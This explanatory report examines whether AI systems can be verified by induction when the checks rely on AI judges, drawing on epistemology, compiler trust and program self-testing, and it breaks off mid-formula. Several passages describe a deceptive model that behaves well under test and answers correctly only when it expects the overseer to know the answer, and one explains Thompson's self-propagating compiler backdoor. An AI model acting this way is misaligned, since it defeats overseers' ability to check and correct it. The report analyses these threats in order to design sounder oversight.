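# Inductive verification of learned AI systems and the circularity problem

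## What is an inductive argument about a learned system?

Inductive verification is a way of proving that a system stays safe however long it runs. The proof shows that the system is safe at the start and that no single step takes it from a safe condition to an unsafe one. Computer scientists have argued this way about ordinary software since the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out rules for proving facts about programs. Modern AI systems are harder to verify because nobody wrote the rules they follow, and because the people who check them increasingly use AI to do it. The circularity problem is that an argument for a system's safety may then rest on answers from that same system or a closely related one.

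### A counter that is always even

Suppose a program holds one number, x. It sets x to 0 and then keeps adding 2 forever. We want to know whether x is always even. Someone who runs the program for an hour sees 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and no odd numbers. But the program never stops, so no one can check every value by watching it run.

Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and adds 2 to x on each pass. A proof by induction shows in two steps that x is even after any number of passes. The base case is that x starts at 0, which is even. For the inductive step, suppose that x is even after n passes, so x = 2k for some whole number k. One more pass makes it 2k + 2, which equals 2(k + 1) and is also even. So x is even at the start, and therefore after one pass, after two, and so on.

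The supposition in the middle, "x is even after n passes", is the induction hypothesis. Assuming it is not circular, even though evenness is what we want to prove, because the hypothesis concerns pass n, the conclusion concerns pass n + 1, and the base case is proved without any hypothesis. A condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step, here "x is even", is an invariant. In Hoare's notation, the step is {x is even} x := x + 2 {x is even}. If the condition on the left holds before the instruction runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards.

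The proof needs both the base case and the inductive step. If the counter x starts at 1, the inductive step is still valid, because an even number plus 2 is even, but x is never even. If x starts at 0 but the program adds 1 instead of 2 on its millionth pass, the base case holds and x stays even for the first 999,999 passes, but the inductive step fails and x becomes odd on the next pass.

A true property can still fail as an induction hypothesis. In the original program x never equals 7, but induction can't prove "x is not 7" directly, because 5 satisfies that condition and adding 2 to it gives 7. We can instead prove the stronger condition that x is even, which implies that x is never 7. Much of the work in real verification is finding that stronger condition.

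"Never 7" is a safety property, a stated condition that the system must never violate. For an AI system, the property might be "never leaves the permitted region" or "does not deceive the people supervising it". Induction suits safety properties because any violation would have to occur for the first time at some particular stage. The base case rules out the starting stage, and the inductive step rules out every later one. Promises that something good will eventually happen, such as the counter passing 100, need a different kind of proof.

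"Induction" also has an everyday sense, which is generalising from observed cases. Someone who has seen a counter produce a thousand even values and expects the next one to be even is reasoning this way, and will eventually be wrong if the counter produces an odd value on the millionth pass. Proof by induction, despite its name, is deductive: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Machine learning is inductive in the everyday sense, because training fits a model to examples in the hope that the pattern carries over to new cases. An inductive argument about a learned system therefore applies deductive reasoning to a component produced by generalisation, and most of the difficulties arise from this combination.

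### When nobody can read the rule

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that a person wrote and can read. Suppose a neural network replaces the instruction in the loop, taking the current value of x and outputting the next one. Its trainers gave it a million correct pairs (0 and 2, 2 and 4, and so on) and adjusted its weights, the numbers inside the network, until its outputs matched.

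The base case still holds because x still starts at 0, but the same algebra no longer proves the inductive step. The algebra worked because anyone could read "add 2" and reason about every value of x at once. Anyone can read the network's weights too, but the rule "add 2" isn't written there. The network might follow that rule for numbers like those in its training data and do something else with a number forty digits long. Small networks are a partial exception, because mathematical tools can sometimes bound their outputs.

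Suppose the network can also answer questions. A shortcut is to ask it, before each pass, whether the next value will be even, and to run the pass only if it answers yes. The question could also go to a related network, such as an earlier version or a second one trained on the same data. The inductive step is then that if x is even after n passes and the "yes" is correct, x is even after n + 1 passes. This replaces the algebra with the premise that the answers are correct, so the proof now depends on the system's own judgement. If the evidence for that premise also comes from the system, the argument may assume what it is meant to prove.

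Nobody would bother asking a model about a counter, because a very simple program can check the next value by dividing it by 2 and looking at the remainder. No such simple test exists for "does this large change to our training code contain a subtle fault?" or "is this model hiding something?", and these are the questions on which people are tempted to take a model's opinion.

The overseer is whoever or whatever decides whether a system passes a check. It can be a person, a program, a model or a mixture. A model judge is an AI model that grades the outputs or behaviour of an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of how far it uses AI to build AI. One chart tracks how often Claude's coding sessions succeed. A "Claude judge" counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing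 correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic offers the chart as a measure of progress, not as proof, but a safety argument would have to defend this arrangement, in which Claude judges Claude's work.

Every argument also has a trusted base, meaning the parts accepted without checking. The proof about the counter above assumes that the machine adds the way whole numbers add, and real machines often don't. Suppose the chip stores x as a signed 32-bit number that wraps round when it overflows. Induction on whole numbers seems to prove that x is never negative, since x starts at 0 and adding 2 can't make it negative. But on pass 1,073,741,824, x jumps from 2,147,483,646 to −2,147,483,648, which is still even but is negative. The induction is valid for whole numbers, but the trusted base includes a false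 assumption about the chip's arithmetic. When an overseer relies on a model's answers, the trusted base also includes the model's judgement, unless something else checks it. Trusting that judgement is a far larger and less familiar assumption than trusting a chip's arithmetic.

### What n can count

In the counter, n is the number of passes through a loop. In arguments about learned systems, n is usually the problem size, the training step or the model generation, and the difficulties differ considerably among the three.

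The simplest case is induction on problem size, where the system stays fixed and only the problems get larger. A list of n + 1 numbers is a list of n numbers with one more at the end, so an overseer can compare a system's total for the longer list with its total for the shorter one. The base case is a problem small enough for a person to check unaided.

When n counts training steps, the model itself changes from one step to the next. Training a large model consists of a great many small updates to its weights, and this form of the argument is attractive because each update changes so little. The base case is the untrained network, which has random weights and is too incapable to deceive anybody. The inductive step has to show that if the model has the safety property before an update, it still has it afterwards. The overseer at each update might be a group of people who use the model from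 just before that update.

When n counts generations, much more changes at each step, because each step is an entirely new model, normally more capable than the model checking it. People check the first model themselves, that model helps build and check the second, and so on. Amplification, a proposal for people to supervise each model's training with help from the previous model, has this form, as do plans to hand safety research over to AI.

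The number of steps also matters, because with a learned system one can usually argue at best that the inductive step holds with high probability. If the chance of losing the property at any one step is at most ε, the chance of losing it somewhere in N steps is at most N × ε. If ε is one in a thousand, the risk over ten generations is at most 1%, which some people might accept. Over a million training updates, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. An argument over training steps therefore needs a far smaller ε or a reason why errors don't accumulate.

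### What verification claims that testing does not

A tester runs a system on chosen cases and observes the results. The results apply to those cases and, if the tester drew the cases at random, support a statistical claim about others like them. A thousand random cases without a failure justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a system that handles a million requests a day, that bound still allows up to about 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. A deceptive model, one that behaves well when checked in order to avoid correction, would break that assumption, because its conduct under test would be weak evidence of its conduct elsewhere.

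Verification makes a claim about every case in a stated class, including cases nobody has run. For the counter, that means every pass. Such a claim requires a property stated precisely enough to reason about, a sound trusted base, and an actual argument for the inductive step. "Even" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive its overseer". Arguments about large language models therefore tend to follow the outline of an inductive proof but use test results and model judgements to support the steps. This can still be worth doing, but however rigorous the outline looks, the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest support for any step.

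### Why the question is practical in 2026

The version of the argument that runs over generations was mostly a thought experiment while people wrote the code for AI systems and ran the experiments themselves. It now comes close to describing how some companies work. According to Anthropic, as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company put the figure for September 2026 above 90%, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also states that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next".

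These numbers are self-reported and need to be read with some care. The filing does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and it acknowledges that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. Anthropic itself warned in June that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The figures also don't support a simple ranking of companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts Google's figure at 75% of new code, reviewed by human developers, but Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* cautions that some firms count new code and others count shipped code or AI-assisted work. Still, the circularity problem does not depend on whether the true share is 70% or 90%.

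Models have also taken over part of the research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). One project in Anthropic's account is closely related to the subject of this report. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. This was AI doing research on supervision,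 but it was not AI working out unaided how to supervise its successors. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Claude is also doing more of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That result is useful, but Anthropic describes those bugs as mistakes that its engineers made and missed. The result may not hold for code that Claude wrote, since the writer and reviewer may share the same blind spots. Business Standard reports that, according to the filing, Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits as well.

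Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of frontier models with full autonomy and without meaningful human oversight or understanding, if that ever becomes technically possible. The statement appears in an amended version of the filing, which Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes.

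## What exactly is circular, and when is it a fault?

Suppose a company uses model 4 to check model 5, and a critic calls the resulting safety argument circular. The critic might mean that the argument assumes its own conclusion, which is a fallacy, or only that it assumes model 4 was safe, which is ordinary induction. The critic might instead mean that the company relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable, or that somebody would have to check model 4 as well, then check that checker, and so on. These last two objections are harder to assess.

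### Assuming the conclusion, or the step before it

P(n) is the claim that model n has the safety property. An argument from P(5) to P(5) is valid, because the conclusion is true if the premise is, but it can't establish anything. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) calls this logical circularity and points out that anyone entitled to assert the premise had no need of the argument.

Assuming P(4) to prove P(5) is just using the induction hypothesis, and it is sound as long as the support for P(4) comes from earlier models and ultimately from the base case. That order is easy to lose. Suppose the records on model 4 are sparse, so the company has model 5 audit it, and model 5 finds it safe. The case for P(5) then depends on P(4), and the case for P(4) depends on P(5). It may well be true that each model is safe if the other is, but this establishes only that they are either both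 safe or both unsafe. Having the models audit each other again won't change this, so someone has to establish the safety of one of them by other means.

The hypothesis also has to be strong enough to support the inductive step, as with "never 7" in the counter. An honest model 4 might still overlook a flaw in model 5. P(4) therefore has to include the ability to recognise an unsafe successor, and the company has to prove that model 5 has this ability before using model 5 to check model 6. An argument that proves honesty at each generation but relies on unproven competence is incomplete, though not circular.

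### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The circularity that matters most for AI oversight is what Alston calls epistemic circularity, in which a person has to rely on a source to obtain the evidence that the source is reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises. Alston's example is sense perception. To show that the senses are reliable, someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, checks each one, and finds that 97% are true. No entry in that record is about reliability, but to check the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the checker had to look. Using a camera wouldn't remove the circularity, because someone would have to look at the photograph.

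Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000, which Titelbaum lays out in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has never found out whether it is. One day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and from this and the reading she concludes that the gauge was right. She does the same the next day with a different reading. In Barnett's version, in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she continues for ten days, concludes that the gauge has been right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

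Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes are reliable and so, as it happens, is the gauge. Her deductions are correct, and generalising from a good record is normally reasonable. Every step therefore seems justified under the theory, although she never looked inside the tank. Titelbaum shows that the problem arises even without generalising. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" from a single reading that it was always right.

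An auditor would be doing what Roxanne does if he used a model to grade a thousand answers, accepted each grade as correct, and recorded that the model had been right a thousand times. Nobody would do this openly, but an auditor could do a less obvious version of it by comparing the model's grades with an answer key that came from the same model, or from one trained to imitate it.

Stewart Cohen calls the general problem "easy knowledge". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before that person knows the source is reliable. On such a theory, the person can use knowledge gained from the source to show that the source is reliable, which seems far too easy.

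*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) retells Cohen's best-known case, which is set in a furniture shop. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in front of them may be white with red lights shining on it. The table's red look can't settle his worry, because a white table under red lights would look the same. Cohen could still argue that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights, and each step would follow from the one before. Similarly, a reviewer's verdict that some code has no bugs implies that the reviewer missed none, but it isn't evidence of that.

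Barnett argues that the basic mistake is to trust a source of unknown reliability on any matter, and that trusting it about its own reliability is only a special case. Never asking a source about itself therefore wouldn't avoid the problem. Some philosophers disagree, because they think people may sometimes trust a witness without prior evidence of reliability. If Barnett is right, an overseer who has no grounds for believing a model's answer to "are you safe?" has no better grounds for believing its answer to "is this code safe?"

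### Alston's defence of the circle

Alston nevertheless thinks that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeming to see a tree gives someone good reason to believe that a tree is there, as long as she has no strong reason to think otherwise, and that she doesn't first need to prove that her eyes are reliable. She can then have good reason to believe every entry in the track record, and the record can give her new support for the reliability of her eyes. She was relying on her eyes in practice, but on Alston's view she could do so without having already justified a belief in their reliability.

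Critics may want her to prove first that seeing is reliable. Alston replies that this demand would never end. If seeing the tree isn't enough without proof that seeing is reliable, then seeing plus that proof shouldn't be enough without proof that the combination is reliable, and so on. Some condition has to be sufficient on its own, and he sees no reason why seeing the tree can't be that condition.

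He also admits that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since that person would reject every entry in the record. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that believers in crystal balls could defend them in the same way, because if crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. He calls this defence "a stone instead of bread" for someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

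The defence also requires that there be "no strong reason to think otherwise". The encyclopedia gives the case of a person who has come to doubt her colour vision. That doubt undermines all her colour judgements, so she can't remove it with a record made up of those judgements. An overseer is in the same position if graders rewarded a model during training for answers that looked good to them. The overseer then has a specific reason to wonder whether the model's reassuring answers are true, and more reassurance from the model doesn't remove that reason. Even if Alston is right about eyesight, his defence doesn't help this overseer, who needs evidence other than the model's answers.

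Such evidence is often available. Alston was writing about what he called basic sources, where any decent argument that the source is reliable has to draw on the source itself. Perception is plausibly one, since nobody can examine the physical world without using the senses at some point. A fuel gauge isn't, because Roxanne can use a dipstick. People can also check many of the things a model does independently, by running the program it wrote or looking up the fact it stated. On harder questions, such as whether an enormous codebase contains a deliberately hidden flaw, they may have no practical way to check without a model. The model would then be closer to a basic source. People might have to rely on it anyway, but that wouldn't make its output better evidence.

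Philosophers haven't settled the wider dispute. Bondy argues that Alston's defence faces serious difficulties even where it was meant to apply. Certifying a method by its own results looks illegitimate, but if the method is legitimate, it is hard to say why one couldn't use it for this too. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) still treats this puzzle as open.

### Who verifies the verifier?

The obvious way to rule out Roxanne's procedure is to forbid using a source before establishing that it is reliable, but this leads to the regress. Roxanne must know that the gauge is reliable before she trusts a reading, and to know that, she must compare some readings with the contents of the tank. She can check the contents with a dipstick, but she must first know that the dipstick is reliable, which requires another source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the criterion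 and traces it to the ancient sceptics. People have finitely many sources, so they must eventually return to one they have already used or accept one without proof.

Alston concludes that nobody can fully justify any belief by giving an argument for each premise, an argument for each premise of those arguments, and so on. He doesn't think this makes knowledge impossible. People can examine any particular assumption by relying on others for the time being, but they can't examine all of them at once.

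The question "who verifies the verifier?" can be asked of every argument, even the proof that the counter is always even, where somebody could ask who checked the algebra. So it isn't by itself a reason to reject AI-assisted verification in particular. Whether the regress can ever logically end is a separate question, but in practice people stop somewhere, and some stopping places are much better than others. If a large model is used to check a program, and a still larger model to check the first model, each step adds something harder to understand. There is less to take on trust if the model has to supply a proof and a short program that several people have read checks each line. The chip and the short program could still be faulty, but people know a great deal about how such things fail.

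### Would the check have come out differently?

Titelbaum's diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake doesn't depend on settling any of this. He starts from an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." Roxanne can predict before she starts that she will record a match whatever the gauge reads. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. At the start, the person has no justification for the claim, knows that she won't end up with justification for its opposite, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it. He argues that, apart from odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification should allow all three conditions to hold at once.

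His other example is about a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. Every tale he tells is true, but the king has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, because he would have heard equally convincing tales if it were false. A deceptive model puts its overseer in the king's position, because under test it gives the same answers as an honest model would.

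Vogel had raised a difficulty for this kind of diagnosis. Someone who checks whether she is conscious can only get the answer yes, yet she surely knows that she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that whenever she can check, she already has justification for the answer, so the case doesn't fit his definition. The rule covers questions that are open when the checking starts, and whether a new model is safe is normally one of them.

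An overseer can turn the diagnosis into a practical test by asking whether the check would have come out differently if the property were false. The answer is usually a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound model passes ÷ chance that an unsound model passes)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is sound, so the odds are 1 to 1. The overseer asks the model whether it is safe. If sound and unsound models both report "safe" 99% of the time, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1, and the probability stays at 50%. Asking again doesn't help if both kinds of model keep answering alike. The answer can even count slightly against the model. If sound models express doubt more often and report "safe" only 90% of the time, while unsound ones still report it 99% of the time, a report of "safe" lowers the probability to about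 48%.

Now suppose the overseer uses an outside check that passes every sound model but only 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 new models, 50 are sound and all 50 pass. Of the 50 unsound models, 10 pass and 40 fail. So 50 of the 60 models that pass are sound, and a pass raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 83%. A failure lowers it to zero, because only unsound models fail. Before running the check, the overseer expects a 60% chance that the probability will rise to 83% and a 40% chance that it will fall to zero. These average out to the original 50%, so a pass can raise the probability only if the model might have failed.

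How the property might be false also matters. Barnett describes a visitor, Raymond, on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, and fools say yes half the time. If all three types are equally common, a yes raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to only 40%, and the gain comes entirely from ruling out some of the fools. If Raymond instead asks whether 2 + 2 = 4, knaves have to say no, so a yes raises the chance to 67%.

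A model that makes random mistakes will tend to contradict itself, so an overseer can catch many of its errors by asking the same question in several forms. This check won't catch a model that is wrong in a consistent way. A deceptive model would be harder to catch than the knave in a logic puzzle, who always lies and so has to answer "2 + 2" wrongly. The model could give correct answers whenever it expected the overseer to know them.

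A second outside check helps to the extent that it catches the ten unsound models that passed the first. Suppose it also passes 20% of unsound models, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It then passes two of the ten, so 50 of the 52 remaining models are sound and the probability of soundness rises to 96%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first check, all ten pass again and the probability stays at 83%, although the overseer now has two favourable reports. If it passes five of the ten, the probability is 91%. A model that passed ten independent checks would have odds of nearly 10 million to 1 of being sound, whereas ten copies of one check would still give a probability of 83%.

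Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems' blind spots are correlated. This is a prediction within an economic theory, so researchers have to measure how far the errors of actual models coincide.

The figure of 20% also needs support, and Roxanne's problem would return if it came from the model under test. An overseer could instead plant known faults in some models and count how many the check misses, but real faults may be subtler than planted ones. If the check actually passes 60% of unsound models, a pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 62.5%.

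### Thompson's compiler

Programmers met a clear case of this problem long before anyone worried about model judges. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run but people find very hard to read. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the existing version to compile the next one.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to exploit this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He started with a compiler that detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and added a back door, so that a password known to him would always work. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made the compiler also detect when it was compiling a compiler and insert both behaviours into the result. He could then delete every trace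 of them from the source code. When someone used the corrupted compiler to compile the clean source, the new compiler was corrupted too.

Thompson's trap is an invariant because every compilation preserves it. A programmer who reads all the source code and recompiles everything will find nothing wrong and end up with another corrupted compiler. Compiling clean source gives a clean compiler only if the compiler used is already clean, and the programmer can't tell that from the source code.

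David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the original compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin. The machine code of the resulting compiler will differ from the original's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code prescribes. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the original is clean, it also behaves as the source prescribes, so both should translate that source identically, and the final result should match the original bit for bit. This assumes that the original came from compiling its own source with itself, and that compiling the same thing twice gives the same output.

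If the original compiler contains Thompson's trap and the second doesn't, the comparison shows a difference. The second compiler needn't be especially trustworthy. It can be slow and buggy, and can even contain an unrelated back door. A fault that doesn't affect this source code doesn't change the result, and one that garbles the translation will most likely cause a mismatch and a false alarm. A corrupted original passes only if the second compiler puts the same trap into what it builds, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which is hard if the tester chooses the second one unpredictably.

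A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is acceptable, which isn't possible for a neural network because nobody has readable source code that specifies what the weights should do. Training a second network on the same data normally gives different weights even when nothing is wrong, so a bit-for-bit comparison would not show whether there is a hidden fault. An overseer can compare how the two networks behave, but then has to decide which differences matter and allow for faults that both learned from the data.

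## Can a program be checked by using its own answers?

For some mathematical functions, a program can be checked by using its own answers, because the right answers to different questions have to be consistent with each other. Someone who chooses the questions at random can therefore find out whether the program is mostly right without knowing any of the answers in advance. Roxanne, by contrast, had nothing to compare her gauge's readings with, so the gauge would have looked accurate whatever it showed.

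*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced the program checker, a short randomised procedure that calls the program it is checking and examines the outputs. For a given input, the checker must determine with high probability either that the program's answer is right or that the program makes a mistake on some input, not necessarily this one. The checker must pass a program that makes no mistakes.

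*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) describes two procedures. A self-tester estimates how often the program is wrong on random inputs and passes it if errors are rare enough. A self-corrector then uses a program that is right on most inputs to find the right answer for any input, even one the program gets wrong.

A tester that computed the function itself and compared answers would be a second program for the same job, and programmers often make the same mistake twice, as Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The theory therefore requires the tester to run faster than any correct program for the function, not counting the time spent on calls to the program being tested. This ensures that the tester does something other than compute the function.

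### Remainders

Warmbrand's first example is the mod function, which gives the remainder after a division. Suppose a program that computes remainders after division by 7 is right on four fifths of the numbers from 0 to 699, and nobody knows which ones it gets wrong. We want the remainder for 100, which may be one of them.

Instead of asking the program about 100, we ask it about two numbers that add up to 100 when counting returns to 0 after 699. We draw the first at random from the range, say 437. The second is then 363, because 437 + 363 = 800 and 800 − 700 = 100. The program gives 3 for 437 and 6 for 363. These add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, as 100 does. Returning to 0 after 699 doesn't change the remainder because 700 is a multiple of 7.

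Each of the two numbers was equally likely to be anything in the range, so each had at most a 1/5 chance of being a bad input. The chance that at least one was bad is therefore at most 2/5, even though the two numbers depend on each other, and the sum is right at least 3/5 of the time. If we repeat this with a few hundred fresh random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in a thousand, even if the program is wrong about 100.

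The corrector relies on the program being mostly right, which the self-tester has to establish. One test draws two random numbers and compares the program's answer for their sum with the sum of its answers for each. Scattered errors cause mismatches. But a program that always outputs 0 passes, since 0 + 0 = 0, and so does one that finds the remainder of 2x instead of x. A second test catches both by checking that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the program's answer, with 6 going back to 0. This second test is needed to show that the program computes the right function, because the first shows only that its answers agree with one another. An overseer who asks a model the same question in several forms is also testing only whether its answers agree.

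For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a tester that, with 99.9% confidence, fails any program that is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs and passes any program that is wrong on at most 1/864. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. The tester takes about 9,550 rounds of the first test and 265 of the second. If a program passes, the corrector needs 83 rounds of four calls each to reach the same confidence on any particular input.

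### The permanent of a matrix

Remainders are easy to compute without these methods. The permanent of a matrix is much harder to compute, and checking a program that computes it requires a real induction.

The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column, and the sum includes every such product. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc, so rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) give 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, here giving 4 − 6 = −2. Computers find determinants quickly, but Rao (2020) explains in *Lecture 14* that a fast method for permanents would prove P = NP, giving fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

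The permanent of a 1 × 1 matrix is its only entry, so anyone can check that case by looking. To expand a larger permanent into smaller ones, we multiply each entry in the top row by the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, and add the results. For the matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 5) and (3, 4, 6), this gives 2 × 32 + 0 × 21 + 1 × 10 = 74. The last smaller permanent, 10, is the one from the previous paragraph.

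The permanent also has a random self-reduction, which means we can compute its value for any matrix from its values for random ones. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, so there are finitely many matrices to draw from. If p is larger than the true answer, the remainder equals the answer.

Suppose we want the permanent of the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), but the program may be wrong about M. We draw a random matrix X, say with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and ask the program about M + X, M + 2X and M + 3X. The permanent of M + tX is

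(1 + t)(4 + t) + 2(3 + 2t) = t² + 9t + 10

so the right replies are 20, 32 and 46. We don't need to know this formula. We only need to know that the permanent is a quadratic in t, because three values determine a quadratic. Its value at t = 0 is 3 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 46 = 10, which is the permanent of M, and we never asked the program about M.

For a k × k matrix, the polynomial has degree at most k, so the method takes k + 1 queries. Each query on its own is a uniformly random matrix. If the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of k × k matrices, the chance that any of the k + 1 replies is wrong is at most 1/3, so the result is right at least 2/3 of the time. We can again repeat the process and take the most common answer.

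### From each size to the next

Paul Christiano's notes on a class that Madhu Sudan taught at MIT, *Lecture 16* (2009), describe an induction on the size of the matrix. Christiano later proposed amplification, also called iterated amplification, for supervising successive generations of AI.

Suppose the program has passed at size k. We draw a random matrix of size k + 1 and ask the program for its permanent. Then we expand the permanent into k + 1 smaller ones, compute each with the self-corrector, and combine them as the expansion requires. If the result differs from the program's answer, the program has made a mistake somewhere. If the two agree on enough random matrices, the program passes at size k + 1. Once it has passed at the size we care about, we can use the self-corrector to check its answer for any particular matrix.

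The notes allow the program to be wrong on up to 1/k of the k × k matrices, which is too many for this argument. The corrector makes k + 1 queries, each with up to a 1/k chance of a wrong reply. Those chances can add up to more than 1, so we would have no guarantee that all the replies in a batch are ever right. Rao uses a limit of 1/(3(k + 1)), which repairs the proof. At k = 10, this limit is 1/33. A program that is wrong more often than that has less than a 32/33 chance of passing one random test and less than a 0.1% chance of passing 225 in a row. This calculation ignores the corrector's own error, but 400 repetitions bring that below one in a billion for each smaller permanent.

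Computing the permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix directly would be far quicker, but this method saves work on larger matrices. Working up to 100 × 100 with these settings takes a few hundred billion queries, whereas the best known direct methods take around 10³⁰ steps.

### Why this is not circular

The program helps to test itself at every size, but we never use its answers at a given size to justify trusting them at that size. The evidence for each size depends on the next smaller size, down to 1 × 1 matrices, which we can check by looking.

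If the tests at each size have a 0.1% risk of missing a bad program, the overall risk of passing one stays at about 0.1% however many sizes there are. The risks don't add up as they do in the N × ε bound for a chain of uncertain steps, because the program is the same throughout. A bad program has a smallest size at which it is wrong too often. It is good enough at the size below, so the corrector works there and supplies reliable values for the comparison. The tests at the bad size therefore catch the program with a probability of 99.9%, and only those tests have to work.

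Correction also stops errors from building up. If we used the program's raw answers for the smaller permanents, an error rate of ε at size k could make the comparison wrong up to (k + 1) × ε of the time at the next size. A rate of one in a million at 2 × 2 would be multiplied by 3, then by 4, and so on, and by 10 × 10 the bound would exceed 1. With correction, we can compute the smaller permanents as reliably as we like from any program whose error rate is under the limit.

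Because the queries are random, a program that gives a fixed answer to each query also can't do well in testing and badly in use. Whichever matrix the user cares about, the corrector sends the program only random matrices, which look the same as the ones in the tests.

### A prover that adapts

A program with a memory could answer every test correctly, then reply 11 instead of 10 when someone asked about the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The corrector would next query M + X, from which the program could work out X and predict the other two queries. If the program added 1 to all three right answers and replied 21, 33 and 47, the corrector would calculate 3 × 21 − 3 × 33 + 47 = 11 and confirm the false answer. A fixed program that added 1 to every answer would fail at the 1 × 1 stage.

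An interactive proof deals with this by treating whoever answers the questions as an untrusted prover with unlimited power. The prover tries to convince a verifier, an efficient procedure that makes random choices, that a claim is true. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gave an interactive proof for the permanent.

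The verifier starts with one claim, such as "this N × N matrix has permanent s", and keeps a list of claims as the matrices get smaller. An expand step replaces a claim about an r × r matrix with r claims about the smaller matrices in its expansion. The verifier rejects if the values in the new claims don't add up to the value in the original claim. If they do add up but the original claim was false, at least one new claim must be false.

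A shrink step merges two claims, "C has permanent c" and "D has permanent d", into one. The verifier asks for the polynomial that gives the permanent of C + x(D − C), and the prover sends a polynomial g. The verifier rejects unless g(0) = c and g(1) = d. If g passes this check but either original claim is false, g can't be the true polynomial. The verifier then picks a random number a from the p possibilities and keeps only the claim that C + a(D − C) has permanent g(a). Two different polynomials of degree at most r agree at no more than r points, so if g is wrong, the new claim is also false unless a is one of those points.

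Here the invariant is that at least one claim on the list is false. Let s(r) be the greatest chance that any prover can get a false claim about an r × r matrix accepted. An expand step never turns a false claim into a list of true ones. Each of the r − 1 shrink steps that follow does so with a probability of at most N/p. So

s(1) = 0

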